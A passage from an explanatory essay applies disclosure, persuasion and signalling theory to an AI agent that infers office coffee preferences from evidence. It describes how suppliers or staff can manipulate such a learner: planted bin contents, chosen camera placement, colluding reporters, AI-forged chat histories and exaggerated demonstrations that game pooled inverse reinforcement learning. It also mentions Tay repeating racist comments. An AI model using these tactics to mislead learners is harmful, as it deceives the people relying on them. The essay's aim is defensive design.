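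If the agent learned nothing from silence, it would assume that a silent supplier had the average score of 3. A supplier with a 4 or a 5 would then show its sheet. The silent suppliers would now be those with a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a supplier with a 3 would show its sheet too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a supplier with a 2 would also show its sheet. Only a supplier with a 1 has no reason to, so the agent can read silence as a 1. Economists call this argument *unravelling* and credit it mainly to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the same steps for firms deciding whether to disclose information to investors.

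Unravelling happens only if the agent knows that the supplier has the evidence. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers have no information about their goods, sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Suppose no tasting took place half the time, and the agent cannot tell when. The supplier now hides a 1 or a 2 and shows anything higher. Silence usually means there was no tasting, so the agent's estimate after silence is about 2.6. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* reaches a similar outcome when tests are sometimes inconclusive.

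This condition often fails for a physical scene. The driver could remove light-roast bags from the bin instead of adding dark ones, and the agent would have no reason to think any were missing. If the office kept a numbered receipt for every bag staff bought, a gap in the numbers would show that someone had removed a receipt.

The argument can also fail because of what the receiver already knows or wants. *Silence is Safest* concerns senders who are unsure of their audience's preferences and so may not know which news would count as good. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that unravelling is not robust if the receiver has any private information about the sender, however weak. A sender with good news may then stay silent because it expects the receiver to think well of it anyway. Harbaugh and To found that 33 of 121 faculty members in departments without doctoral programmes used a title such as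 "Dr." in their voicemail greeting, compared with 6 of 128 in departments with them. An agent that assumed the worst about everyone who omitted a title would misjudge the faculty in departments with doctoral programmes.

Real receivers are often not sceptical enough for unravelling to work. In experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers thought too well of senders who stayed silent. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who withheld more had beliefs that made withholding look worthwhile.

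A supplier might also avoid finding out bad news. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who investigates in private and has only a limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. Such scepticism lets the receiver infer scores that the supplier hides, but not the result of a tasting that the supplier decided not to hold.

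### A stager who chooses what the system sees

The supplier may be able to choose the agent's source of evidence instead of the evidence itself, for example by donating the camera and deciding which bin to mount it above. Frechette (2017) sorts models of communication by whether the sender's messages are verifiable and whether the sender can commit to a way of reporting. Cheap talk has neither property, and the disclosure model has only verifiability. *Bayesian persuasion* gives the sender full commitment.

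The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but has to report the full outcome truthfully.

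With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge knows this, so an incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants, so the judge convicts 60% of the time.

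The incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which is just enough to turn odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. The judge reasons correctly but gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. After the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so the total of correct verdicts is still 70.

The supplier can use its camera in the same way. Suppose that 30 of every 100 offices prefer dark roast. The supplier needs to put the camera where it will show mostly dark-roast bags in all 30 of those offices and in 30 of the other 70, perhaps above the bin where visitors leave their rubbish. An agent that knows these proportions and where the camera is will still order dark roast for those 60 offices.

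Bayes' rule sets a ceiling on what the supplier can achieve. The agent's probabilities after seeing the evidence must average out to the probability it started with. If it starts at 30% and orders dark roast only when the probability reaches 50%, it can reach that level in at most 60% of cases:

share of cases in which the agent orders dark roast ≤ starting probability ÷ probability it requires

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication, so notes, score sheets and planted bags cannot exceed this ceiling. Designers can lower it by making the agent demand stronger evidence. If the agent required a probability of 90%, the supplier could win at most 33 offices in 100. The supplier's best choice would then be a much more accurate camera position that misled the agent about only 3 of the 70 light-roast offices. If no such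 position existed, the agent would get fewer orders right under the stricter rule.

The ceiling applies only if the receiver knows how its evidence is generated, which Kamenica (2019) states as a premise of the approach. A naive learner doesn't know this, so a supplier that plants bags everywhere can win all 100 offices.

### When can a stager commit?

The model assumes that the receiver sees which investigation the sender chose, and that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings that come close to meeting these conditions. Prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the defence. Leading medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test cannot hide the outcome from the people watching.

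The donated camera could meet the assumption if everyone can see where it hangs and its pictures go straight to the agent. The supplier might also be able to delete pictures without changing the outcome, because the agent would treat a missing picture as evidence against dark roast. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can withhold results, but not fake them, ends up in the same position as one who must report everything, as long as the receiver knows which investigation took place.

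The delivery driver does not meet that condition, because the driver looks into the bin before deciding what to add, and nobody else knows that there was a choice. If the supplier planted in only some weeks, the bin would still be partly informative, but the supplier has no reason to hold back, since each Thursday it would gain by planting again. An agent that expects this and starts at 30% will always order light roast. The supplier would therefore gain from being unable to touch the bin, because an agent that trusted the bin a little would sometimes order dark roast.

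### Several stagers with different interests

An agent that hears from several biased people might be able to offset their biases. Suppose two colleagues both know θ and both want slightly more dark roast than the staff do. The agent could believe whichever colleague names the lower share. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by naming a higher share, which the agent would ignore, and would lose by naming a lower one.

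Two people can defeat this rule by agreeing over lunch to add five points each. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, since reporting the truth would only reduce the order. Battaglini (1999) points out this weakness in a working version of his paper on the subject. He also considers experts with opposite biases, where the receiver can sometimes get the truth by responding to disagreement in a way that both dislike. But honest mistakes can also make experts disagree, and he shows that with even a tiny chance of error, there is no equilibrium in which both report a single quantity truthfully.

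A better method is available when a decision has more than one dimension. Battaglini (2002), *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that with at least two senders and two dimensions, the receiver can learn everything the senders know, except in special cases, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose the agent has to choose how dark a roast to buy and how many kilos. A finance officer wants to buy two kilos less than the staff need but has no view of his own on the roast. A dark-roast lover wants coffee two points darker than the staff do on a ten-point scale but agrees with them about the quantity. Both know what the staff want. The agent should ask the finance officer about the roast and the dark-roast lover about the quantity, so that each controls only the part of the order they have no reason to lie about.

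Few people are biased so neatly, but the method doesn't require it. In Battaglini's main model, where each person's loss grows with the squared distance from their ideal order, the agent can find a suitable combination of roast and quantity to ask each person about. The method fails only if the two people's biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions.

The finance officer and the dark-roast lover could still both gain by agreeing to lie. Each one's loss is the squared distance in points plus the squared distance in kilos between the order and that person's ideal. If both tell the truth, the order misses each ideal by two units, so each loses 4. If the finance officer agrees to overstate the preferred darkness by one point and the dark-roast lover agrees to understate the quantity by one kilo, each loses only 1 + 1 = 2. But if she keeps the agreement and he tells the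 truth about the roast, his loss falls to 1 while hers rises to 5. She has the same incentive to break it. Battaglini proves that with losses of this form, no such agreement can hold by itself.

The two sources could collude if somebody can enforce their bargain. They could sign a contract, or one could pay the other after seeing the order. If both reports come from AI agents with the same owner, the owner can instruct both to lie. The learner would then get both the roast and the quantity wrong, and it would have no warning because the reports agree. Corroboration protects the learner only if the sources cannot coordinate in these ways.

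The method has other limits. Wolitzky describes a result by Ambrus and Takahashi that, under fairly general conditions, no fully revealing equilibrium survives small errors when the possible answers are bounded, as they would be if the office had a fixed budget. Battaglini also assumes that every sender knows the whole truth, whereas people in an office mostly know their own tastes. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl study senders who each hold a distinct but related piece of the information. In their model, cheap talk to a single receiver conveys nothing, although talk to several receivers can convey everything.

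### What the learner may conclude

When evidence takes no effort to arrange, the agent should consider what the sender would have arranged if the opposite were true. A supplier that sells only dark roast would have put up the same "staff favourite" label in an office of light-roast drinkers, so the agent should ignore the label. The colleague with the small bias would have written a different note if θ had been 0.1, so her note gives the agent rough information. If she writes "55% dark, please", the agent may conclude that the right share is above 30%, but it should infer nothing more from the exact figure.

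When the agent does not know who left a note, the note may not help it find out. Staff might sign their notes, use an office nickname or write on a particular pad. A supplier that learned about any of these habits could easily copy it, and would do so as soon as the agent began to trust it. The agent needs some other way to narrow down who wrote the note, such as a record of who had a key to the kitchen that day.

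## When does cost make evidence credible?

Some evidence costs more to fake than the order is worth, unlike an office nickname, which a supplier can copy for free. Such evidence can inform the agent even if the agent doesn't know who produced it, as long as an honest sender can produce it for less.

### Spence's job market

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) develops this idea for employers who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. In his example, members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer and members of Group II are worth 2. Anyone can acquire education, but y units cost y for a member of Group I and y/2 for a member of Group II. These costs include time and effort as well as money. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example.

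Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then acquire either y* units or none, since any other amount costs more without raising their pay. Reaching y* raises an applicant's pay by 1, so the two groups decide as follows:

Group I stays out if y* > 1

Group II acquires the education if y*/2 < 1, that is, if y* < 2

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief about them. If education cost everyone y, no requirement would separate them, because both groups would meet a requirement below 1 and neither would meet one above 1. Spence calls it a "critical assumption" that the signal costs productive people less.

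Spence points out that signalling can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups were equal in size and nobody got an education, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. If the employer instead requires an education level between 1 and 2, members of Group I get 1, and members of Group II get 2 minus an education cost of more than 0.5, so both groups end up with less than 1.5.

### The supplier's sums

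In the coffee office, the delivery driver's trick took the same few minutes whichever roast the staff preferred. Suppose the office now fits the bin with a lock that only staff can open. The supplier can still fill the bin with empty dark-roast bags by sending free coffee for the staff to finish. If they like dark roast, a small promotion costing the supplier 1 is enough. If they dislike it, the supplier has to send far more coffee and offer a gift voucher for every empty bag, at a total cost of 6. In either case, an agent that believes the staff like dark roast will place an order worth 4 to the supplier.

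| | Gain from being believed | Cost of filling the bin | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff like dark roast | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Staff dislike dark roast | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Only the supplier of a liked roast fills the bin, so the agent can trust a full one. The outcome depends on this condition:

cost to an honest sender < gain from being believed < cost to a false sender

Now suppose that cheaper vouchers lower the cost of filling the bin for a disliked roast from 6 to 3. Filling it then yields 4 − 3 = 1, so both kinds of supplier do it as long as the agent trusts a full bin. A full bin therefore no longer distinguishes between them, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

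An agent that understood this would change its behaviour. Suppose it starts with a 30% probability that the staff prefer dark roast and considers both kinds of wrong order equally bad. It can't always trust a full bin, but if it never did, no supplier would pay to fill one. In equilibrium, suppliers of disliked coffee fill the bin in 30 of their 70 offices, and the agent orders dark roast after three-quarters of full bins. A full bin then makes it equally likely that the staff prefer dark or light roast, and a supplier's 75% chance of an order worth 4 just covers the cost of 3 to fill the bin. As with the donated camera, the agent does no better than if it had always ordered light roast.

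A smaller order would restore the separation. If the agent responded to a full bin with a trial order worth 2, the supplier of a liked roast would still gain 1, while the supplier of a disliked roast would lose 1. This works only if the trial order doesn't lead automatically to a larger one.

Raising the cost equally for both suppliers would not help. If filling the bin cost each of them 3, both would do it, and if it cost each of them 5, neither would. Evidence can also be credible when an honest sender pays nothing. A supplier might make a profit of 1 from promoting a popular roast because the staff buy extra bags. The agent could still trust the bin if faking popularity cost 6.

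Evidence can also be credible when it costs every sender the same, if honest senders gain more from being believed. Suppose a promotion costs either supplier 3, but an office that dislikes the coffee cancels after a month, so being believed is worth 4 to the honest supplier and only 2 to the dishonest one. The honest supplier then gains 1 from running the promotion, and the dishonest one loses 1.

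### Handicaps and peacocks

Biologists arrived at a similar idea while trying to explain the peacock's train. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that the ornaments females prefer handicap a male's survival, and are useful to females because they test his quality. A male that has survived with a long train has passed a harder test than a male without one. Zahavi later generalized this into the *handicap principle*, which holds that signals must be costly to be reliable.

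In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) recount criticisms of the original argument. Daughters might inherit their mother's preference and sons their father's handicap, and several early mathematical models found that a preference for handicapped males would not be advantageous. Richard Dawkins objected that, by the same logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Zahavi replied that the waste itself made a signal reliable, and he proposed a special kind of selection that favours waste.

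The principle became widely accepted after Grafen modelled it mathematically in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). He proved that, under fairly general conditions, honest signalling can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no male or female would do better by behaving differently. In the model, a small increase in the signal harms a low-quality male more than it harms a high-quality one. Each male chooses the amount of signal that suits his condition, so low-quality males signal less.

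Penn and Számadó argue that this model has the same logic as Spence's and does not support Zahavi's claim about waste. In the model, males invest efficiently, and signals evolve despite their cost. In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage (2022) attributes some of the confusion to Zahavi's use of "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian logic.

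### Honest signals that cost nothing

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) set out to find every arrangement of costs that would keep a signaller honest. In one of their examples, a chick begging for food wants more than its parent wants to give, and only the chick knows how hungry it is. Begging is honest and stable if the chick does best by asking for exactly the amount the parent wants to give a chick in its condition.

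Let B(z) be the chick's benefit from asking for and receiving an amount z, and let ẑ be the amount the parent wants to give. The researchers add a *trade-off function* T(z), which describes how begging itself changes the chick's prospects. They show that begging is honest if T has this form near ẑ:

T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The second term cancels the chick's gain from asking for slightly more than ẑ. The third makes ẑ the chick's best choice rather than its worst, provided ε is positive. The first term, D, is how much honest begging improves or worsens the chick's prospects. It is the same however much the chick asks for, so it doesn't affect which amount is best.

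Suppose the chick's benefit from z units of food is 10z − z², so it would like 5 units, while the parent wants to give 3. At 3 units, the chick's benefit is rising at a rate of 4 per extra unit. If begging for each extra unit also costs 4, the chick's total becomes 6z − z² plus a constant, which is highest at 3 whatever the constant is. Honest begging may therefore harm the chick, have no effect on it or even benefit it, as long as begging for more than 3 units would cost more than the extra food is worth.

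This example adds the benefit and the trade-off. Other models multiply them, as when a signal lowers the chance of surviving to breed. The terms are then no longer independent, but Számadó and colleagues show that honest signals can still be cost-free or even beneficial. They also cite field evidence that a peacock's train does not hinder movement, and that males with longer trains take off faster.

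### An experiment with students

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested these ideas on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer made half the players signallers and half receivers, and assigned each signaller a high or low quality that the receiver could not see. The signaller sent one of two neutral symbols, and the receiver then decided whether to hand over a resource. Signallers earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource, and receivers earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing a low-quality one.

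The researchers independently varied how much more the "high-intensity" symbol cost than the other symbol, and whether a high-quality signaller paid 100 forints for the high-intensity symbol, got it free or earned 100 forints by using it. This made nine treatments, and each group of students played three of them for 20 rounds each.

| Extra cost of the high-intensity symbol | Honest signals | Decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions |
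|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for both qualities | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Receivers did better than chance only in the last row, where the prize of 1,200 lay between the two costs, as in the coffee example. By the final rounds, about 65% of high-quality signallers used the high-intensity symbol and more than 90% of low-quality signallers avoided it. The cost to honest signallers made no significant difference to honesty, which was 59% when high-quality signallers earned money from the symbol, 57% when it was free and 60% when they paid for it.

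Even the best condition fell well short of perfect separation. Számadó and colleagues suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few for learning. They also point out that players rotated through all the roles, which gave them a reason to keep signals honest, and that some people may prefer telling the truth. The payment tested was also small, at 100 forints, or a twelfth of the prize. The experiment gives good evidence that a difference in costs matters, but weaker evidence that a large cost to honest senders would make no difference.

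### What defenders of costly signalling reply

Some defenders use the term "handicap principle" for something close to Spence's condition. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, suggest that many extravagant traits may first have increased with quality for reasons unrelated to communication, so receivers could already use them as cues. In their account, an extravagant signal is honest because low-quality males would not ultimately benefit from faking it. On this reading, the principle doesn't require waste, and much of the critics' argument doesn't apply to it.

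Defenders can also point out that the standard models assume that the lowest-quality signallers send no signal and incur no cost, and that stronger signals always cost more. If both assumptions hold, honest signals from everyone else must cost something. In their 2023 paper, Számadó and colleagues accept this reasoning and say that the assumptions may or may not be realistic, but they object to treating the result as a law for all honest signals. Számadó, Zachar and Penn maintain this position in *A general signalling theory* (2025), writing in the subtitle that honest signals "are explained by trade-offs rather than costs or handicaps".

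The disagreement matters less for designing a coffee agent than for measuring peacocks, because both sides accept that a signal stays honest when faking it would not benefit the faker. An agent that trusted any signal that seemed to take a lot of effort or resources would make the mistake that the critics attribute to Zahavi. It would also ignore the traces that honest people leave without extra effort as they go about their day.

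### Lies that cost something

In the examples so far, a sender either fakes the evidence or does not, but people can also exaggerate by degrees. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a sender whose costs rise with the size of the lie. These costs might come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

Consider again the colleague who knows the right share of dark roast, θ, and wants 10 percentage points more. Her free note could tell the agent only whether θ was above or below 30%. Suppose she now has to attach a tally of the cups people drank, and that altering it takes more work the further she moves it from the truth:

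colleague's loss = (order − (θ + 0.1))² + k × (claimed share − θ)²

The number k sets how hard it is to lie. In Kartik's formulas, if k = 1 and the true share is 30%, she claims about 40%. The agent corrects for the exaggeration and orders 30%, so her effort in altering the tally gets her no extra dark roast. But if she had reported 30%, the agent would have corrected that figure too and ordered about 20%.

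The agent cannot undo every exaggeration, because nobody can claim more than 100%. When the true share is above about 86%, she always claims 100%, and the agent orders 93%, the middle of that range. Its typical error is still only about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 18 when her note was free.

If the cost of altering the tally falls to a quarter (k = 0.25), she claims about 61% when the truth is 30%, and 100% whenever the truth is above about 62%. The agent's typical error rises to about 7 points.

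Lying costs can also make a strongly biased sender informative. In Kartik's version, the sender conveys some information as long as the bias is below k + 0.25, whereas the limit for free notes was 0.25. Even a supplier's figures may be worth reading if lying is costly enough.

The agent has to know both the bias and the cost of lying, though, to discount claims correctly. Suppose it has learned to subtract 10 points from the colleague's claims, and new software then cuts the cost of altering the tally to a quarter of what it was. When the truth is 30%, she now does best by claiming 46%, and the agent orders 36%. The discount also penalises honest people. If a new employee doesn't know that everyone exaggerates and accurately reports 40%, the agent will order about 30%.

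### What would it cost a false sender?

A rearranged shelf is weak evidence of what people like, because rearranging it takes almost no effort, whoever does it. Someone who prefers light roast may keep it at the front, but a visiting sales representative can move the dark roast there in a few seconds.

Long wear looks more convincing, but its value as evidence depends on how closely the agent can look. Suppose the label on the coffee machine's "light roast" button has faded after two years of use. The people who wore it down made no extra effort, since they were only making coffee. A false sender may be able to produce the same photograph with a few minutes of sanding. It would be much harder to match the wear inside the machine, the stains on the drip tray and the service record.

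A purchase is convincing evidence of a preference only if someone faking that preference would really lose the money spent. An employee who buys light roast with her own money gets coffee she enjoys, so the purchase costs her little on balance. A colleague faking the same preference would pay full price for coffee he doesn't want. But a supplier that buys its own coffee from a shop gets much of the money back through its sales to that shop, and it can drink or resell the coffee. Receipts therefore do more to rule out a scheming colleague than to rule out the supplier.

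A record built up over months can be hard to fake because the faker has to keep up the act for that long. An employee who likes light roast and has made it every morning since spring has made no extra effort. To create a similar record, the enthusiast who brings empties from home would have to carry them in every week, and someone acting out a false taste would also have to go without the coffee they prefer. But one bag of rubbish is enough to fool an agent that looks only at last Friday's bin. The record also has to show when the events took place, because someone could fill in six months of entries in a paper log in one afternoon.

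In each case, the agent should consider how little money and effort it would take to produce what it actually observes, which may be much less than it would take to live the life that would normally produce it.

### Rich stagers and cheaper fakes

A costly fake may still be worth paying for if the gain is large enough. Suppose the coffee agent buys for 50 offices and treats the bin at headquarters as a guide to all of them. Filling that bin for a disliked roast still costs the supplier 6, but being believed is now worth 50 × 4 = 200, so the supplier will pay. If the agent used separate evidence from each office, the supplier would again have to spend 6 to gain 4 at each one.

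A stager may also care little about money. A large company that wants to drive a local roaster out of business might accept a loss on every order for a year, so it would be willing to spend more than an order's ordinary profit. The local roaster may make coffee that everyone likes but have no cash for a promotion. An agent that demanded a full bin would then learn which supplier was richer. Spence warned that a signal may work for only some jobs, because its cost may fall with one ability and not with another.

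AI adds to the problem by making some fakes much easier to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. Before large language models were common, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. A worker whose proposal was one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as one who asked for $26 less, in a sample where prices ran from $30 to $250.

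After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. Galdin and Silbert used data from before the models spread to simulate a market in which written proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Unlike these simulated figures, the decline in the value of tailored proposals appears directly in the platform's records.

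Cheaper imitation can raise honest senders' costs even when the signal still separates the two groups. In Spence's example, suppose a new tool lowers the cost of education for Group I from y to 0.6y, while Group II still pays y/2. The education requirement must now be above 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to keep Group I out, so Group II must spend at least 0.83 instead of 0.5. If the tool lowered Group I's cost to y/2, no requirement could separate the groups.

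*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) finds the same effect in a model where companies sell AI help to people who want to appear able. Low-ability people save more effort with these tools, so high-ability people must produce more to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh what AI saves them. In some cases, standing out is not worth it, and both groups send the same signals. The model also includes evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Requiring enough of this evidence can deter imitation on its own. But requiring somewhat more of it can backfire, because an AI company may respond by changing its product and prices to serve low-ability customers instead.

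The same change affects a coffee agent that learns from digital traces. In a few minutes, a language model can write six months of chat messages praising dark roast in the styles of a dozen employees. It could also generate the edit history of a shared shopping list. The supplier would still need access to the employees' accounts to put these records where the agent would trust them. But if the agent accepts an exported file from anyone, the supplier doesn't need that access and can produce, with almost no work, a record that once represented months of effort.

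## What can people gain by acting out false preferences, and what does it cost them?

A supplier that wants to mislead the coffee agent has to get its bags into the bin or its records into the right accounts. Staff can mislead the agent more easily, because it is supposed to watch them. An employee can change the next order just by changing what she drinks this week. She is also a principal, so the agent cannot protect itself by ignoring her.

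### Pulling the average

Suppose the agent learns from two people, Nina and Omar. It records what share of each person's coffee is light roast and orders the average. Nina wants 60% of the office coffee to be light, and Omar wants 40%. If both drink the mix they like, the agent orders 50%.

If Nina drinks 80% light while Omar stays at 40%, the average rises to 60%, which is exactly what she wants. She can work out how far to exaggerate:

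share to show = 2 × share she wants − share Omar shows

Omar can use the same formula. Against Nina's 80%, it gives 0%, so he stops drinking light roast and the order falls to 40%. Nina would now have to show 120%, but the most she can show is 100%, which brings the order back to 50%. Neither can do better by changing alone. The agent orders what it would have ordered if both had been honest, but Nina now drinks no dark roast and Omar drinks no light. If Omar had not known how the agent decides, Nina would have got the order she wanted.

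Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) gave this problem a general form in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In a *multi-principal assistance game*, one robot acts for several people who may want different things, and only the people know their own rewards. In the version they analyse most closely, each person first demonstrates some behaviour, and the robot then tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. A single person would share the robot's goal, but when there are several, each wants the best result for themselves while the robot aims for the highest total.

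The averaging in the coffee example is cruder than IRL, but a widely used kind of IRL behaves in much the same way. It pools everyone's demonstrations and fits one set of reward weights to them. As in Deep RLSP, the best weights are those at which the feature totals match:

robot's expected feature totals = average of the demonstrated feature totals

Anyone who shifts the average therefore changes what the robot does. With N people, a manipulator should aim to demonstrate N times the totals she wants from the robot, minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrated totals. Nina's formula is the case with two people and one feature.

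The manipulator may not be able to reach that target, just as Nina could not drink 120% light roast, so she looks for the closest possible behaviour. Trying every path through a large grid would take far too long. Fickinger and colleagues instead solve for how often she is in each square at each moment and what she does there, requiring only that these frequencies obey the rules of movement. Finding the closest match is then a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size and not exponentially. The manipulation is therefore not blocked by the difficulty of computing the best lie, which voting researchers have hoped would protect some voting rules in practice. The manipulator does need to know how the robot learns and what the others have demonstrated.

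Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, tried such an attack in a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 time steps. The strategic person valued the first two features at 0.9 and 1 and did not care about the third. She did best by behaving honestly when the other person cared only about the first feature, but when the other person cared only about the third, the solver found a false demonstration that served her better than an honest one. The solution was approximate because the solver minimized the distance to the target totals rather than maximizing her reward directly.

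### Gibbard's theorem

A theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1978 greatly limits the ways to combine demonstrations without giving anyone a reason to pretend. It concerns *straightforward* procedures, in which everyone has a strategy that serves them at least as well as any other, whatever others do. Gibbard proved that if people's preferences can take any form, every straightforward procedure is a lottery over procedures of two limited kinds. *Duple* procedures have only two possible outcomes. In *unilateral* procedures, one person chooses from a menu and nobody else has any influence.

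The coffee agent could hold a vote between "all dark" and "all light", or draw a name each week and order whatever that person drinks. Nobody would gain by faking a preference under either rule. But the vote would rule out a mixed order, and with the draw, only one person's preference would count each week.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to demonstrations by treating each one as a move in Gibbard's game. The theorem implies that under any acceptable rule, some people will sometimes do best by adjusting their behaviour to what others do. It does not imply that everybody always gains by lying. The strategic person in the grid, for example, had no reason to lie when her partner liked the first feature.

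The theorem does not apply when designers know that preferences have a simple shape. Suppose everyone has a favourite share of light roast and dislikes an order more the further it is from that share. The agent could then order the median of these favourites instead of the average. If a third colleague wants 45%, the agent orders 45%, the median of 40, 45 and 60, and Nina cannot raise that share by drinking more light roast. Fickinger and colleagues set this solution aside because people's rewards in real tasks often have several separate peaks. They also assume that the robot cannot use another standard remedy, which is to charge people for their effect on its decision.

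### Living with the demonstration

Nina had to drink all that light roast. Fickinger and colleagues build their own remedy on costs of this kind, which depend on a person's real preferences, as in Spence's model of education. They call a learning process *collegial* if people get a large enough part of their reward directly from what they do while the robot is watching. Each person then maximizes:

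β × (reward from own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does afterwards)

The number β sets how much the person cares about a demonstration's direct results relative to the robot's later actions. At β = 0, the person chooses a demonstration only for its effect on those later actions.

Nina and Omar would exaggerate much less if they cared even moderately about what they drink this week. Suppose each person's loss is the squared distance between the office order and their ideal, plus the squared distance between what they drink this week and that ideal. Nina then drinks 65% light and Omar 35%. Each exaggerates by 5 percentage points, compared with 40 when they didn't mind drinking the wrong coffee.

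To remove exaggeration completely, the stake may have to be much larger. Fickinger and colleagues consider rewards that are whole numbers between 0 and M, and give this condition for every procedure to be straightforward:

β > M

A person who lies loses at least one unit of direct reward, which is multiplied by β, and can gain at most M from a single robot action. If the robot acts for T steps, the same lie might gain them T × M, so β would have to exceed T × M to ensure that lying leaves them worse off.

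For rewards that are not whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. If people can exaggerate by as little as they like, γ approaches zero and no finite stake is enough. This is why Nina still drinks 5 points too much light roast.

An office would struggle to meet even the simplest version of the condition. If staff value coffees in whole points from 0 to 10, the coffees they drink while the agent is learning must matter to them more than ten times as much as the ones it orders later. But if the agent watches for one week and then orders for fifty, β is about 1/50, which means the later coffees matter about fifty times as much as the earlier ones.

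The longer the robot watches, the more people lose by keeping up false choices. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues work out how many choices the robot must watch before substantial lying is sure to leave a person worse off than honesty. Suppose that Nina's favourite coffee is worth 10 to her and the next best is worth 8, and that the robot will make one choice after watching her. Each false choice loses her 2, and she can gain at most 10 from the robot's choice. The robot has to watch more than 50 choices to ensure that she would do better by being honest throughout than by lying in over a tenth of them. If the robot then made 50 choices instead of one, it would have to watch more than 2,500.

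These figures are for the worst case, which includes even absurd procedures in which one cup of coffee decides everything. With ordinary procedures, a much smaller stake can prevent a good deal of lying. Fickinger and colleagues show this for a vote in which three people choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1.

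Suppose a voter values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that one of the two other voters votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win and gives her 0.4, so she lies. Now suppose she also has to live with the option she votes for, and that this matters as much as the group's decision (β = 1). Honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she tells the truth. A voter with values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would still lie, because lying gives her 0.9 instead of 0.83.

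The share of possible values that can make lying worthwhile falls from one third to one ninth. This share counts every set of values equally, so it does not predict how often real voters would lie. In a grid world, Fickinger and colleagues found that the strategic person became honest once β rose above about 100, and that the total reward for both people increased significantly. The threshold of 100 is not directly comparable to the bound because their solver weighs reward against a squared distance.

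The remedy does little to deter the enthusiast who brings in empties from home, because she doesn't have to drink anything she dislikes. She would have more to lose if the agent recorded what people poured.

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016, was repeating racist comments within 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues also argue that this would not have happened if Tay had read people's work accounts, where comments have consequences. But an employer would punish racist comments whether or not the writer meant them. The threat of punishment would have kept those comments away from Tay without making what people wrote a better guide to what they wanted.

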